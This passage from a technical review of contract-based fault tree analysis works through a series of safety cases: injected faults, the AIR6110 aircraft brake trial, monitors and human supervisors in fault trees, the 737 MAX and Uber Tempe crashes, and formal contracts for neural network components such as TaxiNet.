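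Failures that pass through no port are harder to notice. In Höfig and colleagues' car, one battery powers both ultrasonic sensors but exchanges no data with them, so it has no port and its failure never enters the fault tree. Höfig and colleagues add a separate dependency link, which makes every battery failure a cause of every sensor failure. They accept that this overestimates the danger, since a flat battery, for example, would count as a cause of false obstacle detections.

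### Faults injected into a model with contracts

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard language for describing systems such as aircraft electronics, and an extension called AGREE lets engineers attach contracts to the components. *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a further extension, the Safety Annex, which lets them attach faults too. When triggered, a fault replaces a component's output with a wrong one. For instance, the contract of a brake pedal sensor guarantees that its electrical signal matches the pedal's position. One of the sensor's faults inverts the signal, with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

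Engineers do not have to describe how the fault spreads, because a model checker works this out from the other components' contracts. If the sensor's output sticks at zero, the control unit behaves as if the pilot had not pressed the pedal and commands no pressure, which violates the guarantee that pressing the pedal produces pressure. In AADL's existing error annex, engineers have to write rules that pass a label such as "no service" through every component on the way. Stewart and colleagues warn that these rules can become complex and lead to mistakes.

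Engineers still have to think of common causes themselves, such as an explosion in a compartment that holds both the green and the blue pump. The Safety Annex then lets them declare that one event disables both pumps.

The annex also covers a faulty component that sends different values to different receivers. Stewart and colleagues give an example with four computers that report their identity numbers to one another. One such fault is enough to violate the guarantee that every computer sees the correct numbers. The tool represents the fault by inserting a hidden node on each connection, so that each receiver can get a different value. The contract method of the previous section would need a similar addition because it treats connected ports as the same variable. Under that method, a failed component may send any value, but every receiver gets the same one.

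### One valve in each style

When a meter valve receives a command, it lets hydraulic pressure through to a brake. The table shows how engineers could describe the valve in each style.

| Style | Description of the meter valve |
|---|---|
| Component fault tree | An OR gate leads to the output failure "no pressure" from the input failures "no pressure" and "no command" and the basic event "stuck closed". A second OR gate leads to "unwanted pressure" from "unwanted command" and "stuck open". |
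| HiP-HOPS | Omission of output = omission of pressure OR omission of command OR stuck closed. Commission of output = commission of command OR stuck open. |
| Safety Annex | Guarantee: pressure leaves the valve if and only if pressure arrives and there is a command. Fault "stuck closed": the output pressure is zero. Fault "stuck open": the output pressure equals the input pressure. |
| Contract method | The same guarantee, with no list of faults. |

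The first three styles miss any fault that the engineers don't list. The contract method covers every fault that violates the guarantee, but with a single failure port it does not distinguish a valve stuck closed from one stuck open. Both then count as causes of lost braking, although only a valve stuck closed takes pressure away from the brake. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the guarantee into two contracts, one for each direction of the "if and only if".

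None of the four rows covers a valve that passes only a tenth of the pressure. To cover it, the hand-written styles would need another deviation, such as "low pressure", and the Safety Annex would need another fault. The contract method would need a stronger guarantee, because any pressure above zero satisfies the current one. That guarantee comes from the brake study described below, so the study has the same gap.

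The best style for a project therefore depends on what the engineers know. Hand-written failure logic requires no model of normal behaviour and uses the failure types that safety engineers already work with. Contracts make more sense if the engineers are writing them anyway to check the design. The injected faults then add precision, but the list of them may be incomplete.

### From a fault tree back to contracts

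Engineers can also start with a fault tree and derive contracts from it. *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts* (Jaradat and Bate, 2015) uses sensitivity analysis to measure how far a property of one component can change before it matters for the system. The contracts record these margins, so when a component changes, engineers can find which parts of the safety argument to revisit.

The cooling system from earlier shows how this could work. Suppose the limit on the probability of losing the water is $10^{-7}$, the power supply fails with probability $4 \times 10^{-8}$, and each pump fails with probability $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The total probability of losing the water is then about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. If nothing else changes, pump 1's probability of failure can rise to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ before the total reaches the limit. Pump 1's contract would guarantee that figure, on the assumption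 that pump 2 and the supply stay as they are. Pump 2 has the same margin, but the two pumps cannot both use it, because the total would then be $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The contracts therefore have to refer to one another. Jaradat and Bate extend an earlier technique to derive such linked contracts at several levels, and illustrate it with an example that also exposes limitations.

These contracts limit how often a component fails, whereas the contracts in the previous section describe what it does. They also miss any failure that the analyst left out of the fault tree, because such a failure has no margin to record.

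### Finding the component behind an observed failure

A fault tree covers failures that might happen, but engineers also want to know which component caused a failure that has already happened. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses contracts for this. The method starts with a log of a test in which the system's assumptions held but one of its guarantees did not. A component is at fault if its assumptions held and its guarantee did not. If its assumptions failed, the search moves to whichever component should have ensured them.

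The program first combines the component contracts into a contract for the whole system, recording which component statements it used to derive each system guarantee. When a guarantee fails, the program follows this record back and checks the statements in it against the log, which avoids checking every statement in every contract.

One of their examples has three components:

- Component 1 guarantees $a \leq 2$ if its input $i$ is between 0 and 2.
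- Component 2 guarantees $b \leq 3$ if its input $j$ is between 0 and 2.
- Component 3 guarantees $o \leq a$ and $o \leq b$ if $a$ and $b$ are both at most 5.

Together they guarantee $o \leq 2$. The log shows $i = 1$, $j = 1$, $a = 2$, $b = 7$ and $o = 3$. The record leads to two statements, $a \leq 2$, which is true, and $o \leq a$, which is false, so component 3 is a suspect. But component 3 assumes $b \leq 5$, and $b$ is 7, so the search moves to component 2. Its input was in range, but it violated its guarantee of $b \leq 3$, so it is at fault. The program checked six of the ten statements.

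The larger example is loosely based on Alice, the California Institute of Technology's driverless car in a 2007 competition. When Alice braked at a junction where other cars were waiting, its laser sensors tilted towards the ground and it briefly stopped detecting the cars. When they reappeared, Alice classified them as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them. Graebener and colleagues wrote contracts for perception, planning and tracking, and added a hundred unrelated guarantees to each component to make the search harder. Checking 50 of 656 statements was enough to trace the failure to perception.

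The perception contract guarantees that Alice detects the cars at the junction correctly unless visibility is poor. The log therefore has to record which cars were really there, and an ordinary drive would not supply that information. The verdict could mean that perception was faulty or that its contract lacked an assumption, for example that the car is not braking hard. In the second case, nothing was broken, but the engineers had not foreseen a condition in which the sensors don't work. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for any component that the method identifies as responsible.

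With a complete log, the method is guaranteed to find a faulty component. It cannot find a fault that had no effect on the system's guarantees, or two faults that cancelled out. It also cannot tell whether a component whose assumptions failed was itself faulty. In the example with three components, component 3 might also be faulty, but its contract permits any output when $b$ is above 5.

### The AIR6110 trial

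In the most detailed test of the contract method described here, Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the research institute behind the method, studied a larger wheel brake. The brake comes from AIR6110, a 2011 SAE document that follows the development of a brake for a fictional airliner with eight braked wheels. Bozzano and colleagues modelled the four successive architectures in AIR6110 and added a fifth, ARCH2BIS. The last two columns of the table give the time needed to check that each design works correctly when nothing has failed. One check used a single model of the whole system and a recent algorithm called IC3, and the other used the contracts.

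| Architecture | Design | Components | Contracts | Possible faults | Whole model (seconds) | Contracts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | One hydraulic circuit, one control unit | 100 | 121 | 170 | 57 | 1,428 |
| ARCH2 | Two circuits, two control units | 168 | 129 | 261 | 153 | 103 |
| ARCH2BIS | ARCH2's control units with ARCH4's hydraulics | 168 | 129 | 261 | 153 | 34 |
| ARCH3 | ARCH2 with a single two-channel control unit | 169 | 142 | 261 | 159 | 74 |
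| ARCH4 | ARCH3 with altered hydraulics | 169 | 142 | 261 | 159 | 31 |

Checking with contracts was faster than checking the whole model for the four larger designs, but 25 times slower for the simplest one. When binary decision diagrams were used instead of IC3, checking the whole model took between 45 and 57 minutes for each of the larger designs.

The most useful result was the discovery of a design flaw in the placement of the brake's accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure for emergencies. In ARCH2 and ARCH3 it sits downstream of the selector valve, where an accumulator fault can apply the brakes without a command. AIR6110 reports the problem only for ARCH3 and corrects it in ARCH4, but Bozzano and colleagues found that ARCH2 already had it. The developers in AIR6110 had therefore chosen between ARCH2 and ARCH3 on cost and maintenance without noticing that both were flawed. ARCH2BIS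 shows that they could have corrected the hydraulics one step earlier. The researchers found the flaw through routine checks of the model's behaviour, before they built any fault trees.

Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) found another gap during the safety assessment, described in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system*. AIR6110 joins the commands of the two control units with a simple OR gate, so a failed unit could go on sending wrong commands to the brakes. The researchers replaced the gate with a switch that ignores a unit once its monitor has marked it invalid.

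For the fault trees, they analysed 15 properties of each architecture with seven sets of faults and six limits on cut set size. All but 61 of the 3,150 runs finished within the ten-hour limit. These runs produced flat trees from models with explicit faults, and each took between seconds and hours. The contract method produced hierarchical trees for all the top-level contracts in a few minutes, but those trees can include the false cut sets discussed earlier.

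The trees for ARCH2 and ARCH3 were identical, as were those for ARCH2BIS and ARCH4, so two separate control units appeared exactly as safe as two channels in one box. The models did not include locations, so the trees could not show that a single fire or leak could destroy both channels of a shared box, whereas engineers can install separate units in different parts of the aircraft. Bozzano and colleagues left the analysis of common causes to future work.

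The probabilities are even less conclusive. For ARCH4, the calculated probability that one particular wheel brakes without a command is $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, and any of nine single faults can cause it. The AIR6110 requirement allows about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, but it covers only undetected braking during take-off. The model left out both conditions, so the higher figure does not show that the design is unsafe. Some inputs were also rough estimates. AIR6110 gives a probability of $2.17 \times 10^{-4}$ for the loss of a control unit. The researchers subtracted the monitor's share and divided the rest equally among the unit's 24 other parts.

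The trial is good evidence that these tools can find design errors early and compare variants of a realistic system. Much of that success came from writing the models. AIR6110 omits information its readers are expected to know, and specialists had to supply it. The trial is weaker evidence about everyday engineering, since the tools' developers ran it on a published example. They measured computing time but not the effort of writing up to 142 contracts, and they note that engineers need better help finding out why a refinement fails.

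The brake's components were pumps, valves, pistons, sensors and simple control logic. None was learned, and each had a short, exact rule for its output. The meter valve's rule takes one line of code. The monitor in the control unit also relies on such rules, since it recalculates each braking command from the same inputs and compares the results. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no such rule, so the trial doesn't show whether engineers could give it a useful contract.

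## Tracing a failed monitor or human supervisor to the hazard

A fault tree derived from contracts can include monitors, fallbacks and human supervisors, but it is easy to write contracts that hide them. Bozzano and colleagues had this problem with the control unit of their wheel brake.

### How a single contract hid a monitor

The control unit has two redundant channels. Each reads the pedals, commands the brakes and sets a flag to valid or invalid. An earlier specification gave each channel one contract, which required the channel to either command braking or set its flag to invalid within a time limit after the pilot pressed the pedals. In the fault tree that the method derived from this contract, each channel was a single point of failure, even though the second channel backs up the first.

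A simplified version of the unit shows why. Suppose a switch passes on channel 1's commands while that channel's flag is valid, and channel 2's commands otherwise. The control unit counts as valid if at least one channel does. Its guarantee, like each channel's, is that it commands braking or counts as invalid. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the failures of the channels' contracts, and ignore failures of the switch and the power.

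If channel 1 breaks its contract, it can command nothing and leave its flag at valid, so the switch never moves to channel 2. If channel 2 breaks its contract, the problem is less obvious. Channel 1 can meet its own contract by setting its flag to invalid, even if it works perfectly. The switch then moves to channel 2, which commands nothing and leaves its flag at valid. Either failure is enough:

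$$f_{\text{control}} = f_1 \lor f_2.$$

This is why Bozzano and colleagues split each channel's contract into one for commanding and one for the monitor. The monitor's contract requires the channel to set its flag to invalid if the pilot presses the pedals and it never commands braking. Let $c_i$ be a failure of channel $i$ to command and $v_i$ a failure of its validity monitor. If only $c_1$ occurs, the flag changes and channel 2 takes over. If only $v_1$ occurs, channel 1 still works. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ both occur, both flags change and the control unit counts as invalid, as its guarantee allows. Only a channel whose command and monitor both fail can cause a silent loss of braking:

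$$f_{\text{control}} = (c_1 \land v_1) \lor (c_2 \land v_2).$$

The first tree is technically correct. A channel breaks the single contract only if it commands nothing and leaves its flag at valid, so $f_1$ describes the same situation as $c_1 \land v_1$. But $f_1$ looks like a single failure, and an engineer may well give it the failure probability of the whole channel. If a channel fails to command with probability $10^{-4}$ and its monitor independently fails with probability $10^{-3}$, a silent failure has probability $10^{-7}$. Using $10^{-4}$ for $f_1$ would overstate this by a factor of 1,000. The tree would also appear to break the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

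A monitor appears in the fault tree only if it has its own contract. Without one, the engineers can't see how much the design depends on the monitor, and they have no event to assign its failure probability to.

### A learned detector with a monitor and a fallback

Consider a car with a neural network that detects pedestrians. Assume for now that its engineers have found a way to write these three guarantees:

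- The detector reports every pedestrian in the car's path.
- The monitor raises an alarm whenever the detector has missed one.
- The fallback stops the car in time after an alarm.

Let $D$, $M$ and $B$ be the failures of these guarantees. The hazard is that the car drives on towards a pedestrian. If the detector works, the car brakes normally. If it fails, the car still stops as long as the monitor raises the alarm and the fallback reacts to it. The method therefore gives

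$$\text{hazard} = D \land (M \lor B),$$

with the minimal cut sets $\{D, M\}$ and $\{D, B\}$. If the monitor had no contract, the model checker would have to allow it to stay silent at any time, and the tree would shrink to $D$ alone.

Suppose that, each time a pedestrian is in the car's path, the detector fails with probability $10^{-3}$, the monitor with probability $10^{-2}$ and the fallback with probability $10^{-4}$. If the failures are independent, the probability of the hazard is

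$$10^{-3} \times (10^{-2} + 10^{-4} - 10^{-6}) \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The monitor reduces the danger about a hundredfold, and its failures account for nearly all of the danger that remains. Making the monitor ten times as reliable would lower the remaining danger to about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, while the same improvement to the fallback would lower it by less than 1 percent.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. The figure of $10^{-2}$ must be the probability that the monitor misses a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. A monitor that tends to fail on the same images as the detector will do worse in those cases than on average.

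### False alarms

A monitor that raises the alarm all the time would satisfy the guarantee above. The contract doesn't forbid this, so the derived tree has no event for a false alarm. To cover false alarms, the engineers need another guarantee, that the monitor raises an alarm only if the detector has missed someone. When this guarantee fails ($F$), the fallback brakes hard for no reason, and if another car is following too closely ($R$), it may hit the braking car from behind. This hazard has its own tree, with the cut set $\{F, R\}$.

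False alarms can be a large part of the risk, because a monitor has far more opportunities to raise one than to miss a pedestrian. A monitor that checks the detector ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours. If another car is following too closely one time in a hundred, the false alarms cause $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ rear-end collisions an hour. If the car also meets ten pedestrians an hour, the first tree gives about $1 \times 10^{-4}$ dangerous misses an hour, so the rear-end collisions would be more frequent, though less deadly.

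Engineers can reduce false alarms by letting the fallback react only to two alarms in a row. False alarms would almost disappear if successive checks were independent, but successive images of a scene are very similar, so false alarms would fall by less. The car would also miss the pedestrian if either check failed. If the checks were independent and each had a miss probability of 0.01, $M$ would rise from 0.01 to 0.0199 and the probability of the first hazard would almost double. The two trees share a component, so a change that improves one can make the other worse.

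The split contracts of the brake have the same gap, since they require the flag to change when a channel fails but do not forbid it to change at other times. This matters if the control unit has to guarantee that braking commands always arrive. A healthy channel 1 may then hand over to channel 2 for no reason, so channel 2 is a single point of failure:

$$f_{\text{command}} = c_2 \lor (c_1 \land v_1).$$

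If the monitor's contract also forbids false alarms, the result is

$$f_{\text{command}} = (c_1 \land c_2) \lor (c_1 \land v_1) \lor (c_2 \land v_1).$$

Any loss of braking commands now requires two failures. The last pair is a broken channel and a monitor that rejects the working one.

### Monitors that fail unnoticed

If a detector's computer stops, someone notices at once. A monitor that stops can go unnoticed for months, because a working monitor is also silent most of the time. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the usual formula for such standby equipment. If it fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ and technicians test it at intervals of $T$, the probability that it is out of order at a random moment is about

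$$q \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda T.$$

The factor of one half is there because a failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

If the monitor's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours, it is not working 0.5 percent of the time. A working monitor misses 1 percent of cases, so these failures raise $M$ to about 0.015 and the probability of the hazard to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. With a test before every ten-hour trip, the monitor would be not working only 0.005 percent of the time, and the effect would be negligible.

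A start-up test finds only monitors that have stopped working. If a learned monitor misses the detector's mistakes in heavy rain, it has had that flaw from the start, and an ordinary self-test will pass it every time. The formula does not cover this kind of failure, because the flaw does not begin during service and is not repaired. The probability of the failure depends on how often it rains heavily.

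The order of the failures also matters, because the car is in danger only if the monitor fails before the detector's computer. If the computer fails first, the monitor raises the alarm and the car stops. Suppose that the computer fails at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour and the monitor at $10^{-5}$. On a ten-hour trip that starts with both working, the probability that both fail is about $10^{-7}$, and the dangerous order accounts for half of that. But if technicians test the monitor only every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed when a trip begins averages about 0.005. The probability that the monitor has already failed and the computer fails during the trip is then $0.005 \times 10^{-3} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$, a hundred times that of the dangerous order within one trip. An engineer who looks at a single trip and assumes that everything works at the start would miss most of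 the risk.

Ordinary AND gates and the failure ports of the 2014 method don't represent the order in which failures occur. Dynamic fault trees add gates for cases where order matters. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the priority AND gate and another for a trigger, such as a power cut, that forces several other components to fail.

To calculate the probabilities, software can turn a dynamic tree into a Markov model, which lists the states of the system and the rates at which it moves between them. In our example, the car starts with both parts working. If the detector's computer fails, the car moves to a safe state, because the alarm stops it. If the monitor fails, nothing visible happens, but a later failure of the detector leads to the hazard. A test returns the car to the starting state. Such models become large and error-prone when engineers build them by hand, so the handbook recommends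 generating them from the tree.

### A person as a component

The fallback may be a person, such as a driver who has to take the wheel when an alarm sounds. We can write a contract for this person too. Let $\tau$ be the time that the person needs to avoid the accident:

- Assumption: whenever there is danger, a clear alert reaches the supervisor at least $\tau$ seconds before it is too late.
- Guarantee: whenever such an alert arrives, the supervisor takes the correct action within $\tau$ seconds.

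This separates two situations that accident reports often group as human error. If the alert is missing, unclear or late, the assumption has failed, and the cause is in the monitor or the design. If the supervisor gets a clear, timely alert and still does the wrong thing, the guarantee has failed. Let $H$ be the failure of the guarantee, and let $M$ now include late and unclear alerts. The tree becomes $D \land (M \lor H)$.

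A value for $\tau$ is hard to choose because drivers differ so much. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 systematic review, finds that the average time drivers take to regain control ranges from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A contract needs the share of drivers who take longer than $\tau$ rather than a mean. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow drivers. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argue that researchers should publish the whole distribution.

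The 2026 study also notes that many drivers of partly automated cars intervene without any request from the car. The contract above does not fit them, because it starts with an alert. They need a stricter contract that obliges them to watch the road constantly and notice the danger unaided. The driver is then both monitor and fallback, and the tree is $D \land H$.

For a remote supervisor, the contract has more steps. According to the experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator receives a notification, assesses the situation, sends commands, watches the car carry them out, and hands control back. The car also checks the operator's commands and can intervene. Each monitors the other, which creates the kind of circular dependency that the 2014 method cannot handle.

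The contract should also limit how many vehicles one person supervises. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment in which remote operators guided automated vehicles through road works. Requests went unanswered for longer when operators had more vehicles, and with four simultaneous requests the delays were longest on average and varied most between operators. A failure probability measured with one vehicle per operator is therefore weak evidence about a control room where each operator has four. Experience may also matter. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on this, in which people supervise a simulated robot exploring a tunnel and the researchers compare the time of each intervention with the time of a planned failure.

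### How good are the probabilities?

Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for estimating how often people make particular mistakes. In the usual procedure, as Stamatelatos and colleagues describe it, the analyst identifies the relevant error, finds the most similar one in a database and uses its recorded rate per action. Often the available data don't fit, so experts have to estimate the rate. Analysts may also start with a deliberately high value and look more closely only if it significantly changes the probability of the top event.

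In our example, with the same detector and monitor as before, increasing the supervisor's failure rate from one in a thousand alerts to three in ten raises the hazard probability from $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$, a factor of 28. Expert opinion can easily differ by more than that.

Analysts also generally include errors of omission, such as not responding to an alarm, but leave out errors of commission, in which someone does something harmful. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that there is no clear limit to the wrong things a person might do, and that their probabilities are hard to assess. The contract avoids the need to list these actions, because $H$ covers every response other than the correct one. But the probability of $H$ is still hard to assess, and an estimate based on omission data alone will be too low. A supervisor who grabs the wheel when there was no alert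 doesn't break any guarantee in the contract above, so this error needs its own contract, as the monitor's false alarms do.

Civil aviation has mostly avoided such numbers. A joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 found no method for evaluating the probability that people would make errors when operating a particular design. If the warnings and controls met certain conditions, manufacturers could instead assume that pilots would respond correctly. Two accidents involving the same type of aircraft showed that safety could depend heavily on that assumption.

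### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a function on the 737 MAX, was conventional software with no learned component. When either of the aircraft's two sensors gave a high reading for angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes.

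The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating without cause. Boeing classified this hazard as "major". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions.

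Boeing tested the pilots' reaction in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false reading that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the right procedure while responding to several alarms.

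Let $S$ be a falsely high sensor reading and $K$ the failure of the crew to respond correctly to a clear problem. A fault tree based on Boeing's assumptions would be

$$\text{loss of aircraft} = S \land K.$$

This looks like a design that needs two failures, and $K$ seems unlikely. Now write a contract for the crew. The guarantee is that they correct the movement promptly. The assumption is that they can recognise it, which in the simulator meant a turning trim wheel, a heavy control column and a dropping nose, without competing alarms. But $S$ causes those alarms, so $S$ violates the crew's assumption. The crew's part of the tree is therefore $S \lor K$, and

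$$\text{loss of aircraft} = S \land (S \lor K) = S.$$

The faulty sensor is a single point of failure, which in this method means only that the contracts no longer rule out a crash. On the flight before the first accident, the crew of the same Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. But the FAA does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, so with this tree Boeing would have had to change the design or produce evidence about how pilots cope with all the alarms together.

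Boeing probably would not have drawn this tree. Its engineers would have had to write down the assumption about competing alarms, which they had not simulated. The choice of top event was another obstacle. Engineers classify a hazard before they build a tree for it, and Boeing had already counted on the pilots when it classified this one as major. A tree for "MCAS activates without cause" doesn't include the crew, yet the assumption about the pilots raised its limit by a factor of ten thousand, from the $10^{-9}$ per flight hour allowed for a catastrophic failure to about $10^{-5}$.

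The accidents also fit badly into a Boolean model because both crews did part of what the contract required. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the crew countered the automatic movements more than 20 times over six minutes, and only the last few corrections were too small. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently found the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already too far out of trim.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers examine how all the alerts from a failure affect the pilots' response, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about that response. It thought better methods probably existed by 2019 than in 2002, but found that certification did not require them.

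### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car of Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
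|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually |
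| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car's sensors had worked, and the system reported no faults. But each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This was a functional insufficiency, and the detector's failure port would have been true.

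If the detector's contract had assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks, the fault tree would have shown a failure of the environment. Uber's engineers could have known that this assumption was false, since the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Anyone who compared the detector's contract with the operators' training would have found the contradiction.

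The operator's role in the fault tree depends on which contract she had. If she only had to respond to alerts, the design was wrong even if nothing failed. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared false alarms. The car alerted the operator only after this delay, and only if its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. From 44 miles per hour, the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, plus the operator's reaction time. No alert under this rule could come early enough. A refinement check would have rejected the design, because the assumption in the operator's contract did not follow from the other contracts.

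Uber relied on the stricter contract, in which the operator watches the road and intervenes unaided. An attentive operator could have done so, since the NTSB estimates that she would have had two to four seconds to react. Under this contract the refinement is correct, and the tree gives $D \land H$. The risk then depends mainly on the probability of $H$.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she kept it. If a supervisor is inattentive a third of the time and danger is equally likely at any moment, supervision prevents at most two accidents in three. The 34 percent figure comes from one person on one trip, but Uber had reason to expect the problem. In the eleven months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, although it seldom checked the recordings.

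The NTSB calls this automation complacency and considers it a typical effect of supervising a machine. It cites research in which people became worse at noticing failures as the failures became rarer. $D$ and $H$ are therefore linked in the fault tree. Suppose engineers lower the probability of $D$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$, but the supervisor relaxes and the probability of $H$ rises from 0.05 to 0.3. The probability of the hazard falls only from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. An engineer who kept the old value for $H$ would predict $5 \times 10^{-6}$, one sixth of the actual probability.

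Uber had also removed two other layers of protection. It had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variants and reduced the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. If $V$ is a failure of Volvo's braking and $H_2$ is a failure of the second person to step in, the earlier protections would have given a cut set such as $\{D, V, H, H_2\}$, which the changes reduced to $\{D, H\}$. A tree updated with each change would have shown this, although the second person's main job was to take notes, and no contract obliged that person to watch the road.

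The car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat to monitor its supervisor, but Uber's managers rarely looked at the recordings and had no procedure for reacting to them during a trip. This meant the camera had no contract, so it could not have appeared in the fault tree. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts the operator and a manager when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Engineers can test this guarantee, and its failure can be combined with $H$ under an AND gate.

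## The view that a learned component can meet a formal contract

The fault trees for a pedestrian detector were based on the assumption that engineers can write a guarantee for it. Researchers who think this is possible start from the rest of the system. Instead of pixels, the controller receives a few numbers from the network, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and engineers know exactly what it does with these numbers. They can therefore calculate which errors in them would lead to an accident. The contract forbids only those errors, so it doesn't mention pixels.

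The guarantee compares the network's output with the true state of the world. For example, it might state that whenever a person is in the car's path and within 40 metres, the network reports an object within one metre of that person. The person's true position is a variable in the formula, just as the water flow is in a pump's contract. The car has no access to this value on the road, but engineers can measure it in a simulator or on a test track. Engineers can also leave out of the contract anything the system doesn't need. In the Tempe crash, the software lost track of the woman's movement each time it reclassified her. Braking does not depend on whether an obstacle is a bicycle, so a contract derived from braking would require the network to report the position and speed of anything about to enter the lane.

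Earlier work by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, started from the network. They grouped known inputs that lay close together and had the same correct answer, then used a verifier to check whether the network gave that answer everywhere in the region around each group. They tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in a version that uses 45 small networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. They proved that the network always gives the correct advice in 125 regions, and that it never gives one particular piece of wrong advice in another 52. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of some known inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values, so any collection of such regions would cover only a tiny part of them. The paper also left open how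 to get from these contracts to the safety of the whole vehicle.

### Computing what the network must do

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, solved that problem by starting at the other end. They divide the system in two. One half consists of the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, which they model as a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them. The other half consists of the camera and the network, and they leave it out of the analysis. A program then does the following:

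1. It checks that the system is safe if the network always reports the true state. If it isn't, the engineers have to fix the controller first.
2. It lets the network report anything at any time, and marks every violation of the safety requirement as an error.
3. It works backwards from the errors. If the vehicle can get from some state to an error before the network's next report, that state also counts as an error, because no report could prevent it.
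4. It merges the states that an observer of the reports cannot tell apart. If one of the merged states is an error, the whole group is.
5. It deletes the errors and every transition that leads to them.

What remains describes all the sequences of reports that keep the vehicle safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it the weakest assumption, because it is what the controller has to assume about the network. In the network's own contract it is the guarantee. Let $C$ be the controller and dynamics, $P$ the safety requirement, and $A_w$ the weakest assumption. Then for every possible combination $N$ of camera and network,

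$$C \parallel N \text{ satisfies } P \iff N \text{ satisfies } A_w,$$

where $\parallel$ means that the two run together. A network that satisfies $A_w$ makes the system safe, and one that violates it makes the system unsafe. The contract therefore demands nothing unnecessary, unlike the over-strict pump contract that produced false cut sets.

### The taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

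In the coarsest model, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right of the taxiway, and it is heading left, straight on or right. This gives nine possible reports. Suppose the aircraft is on the right and heading right. If it goes straight on, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns further right, it exceeds 35 degrees, so the controller must turn left. The controller turns left only when the report is "right, heading right", "right, straight on" or "centre, heading right". The contract allows all three reports for this position and heading, although two are wrong.

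Engineers can test a network against a set of such rules, one for each position. They give the network an image taken from a known position and check whether its report is one that the rule for that position allows. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that always passes this test satisfies the weakest assumption. Their industrial partner uses the rules to work out requirements for networks.

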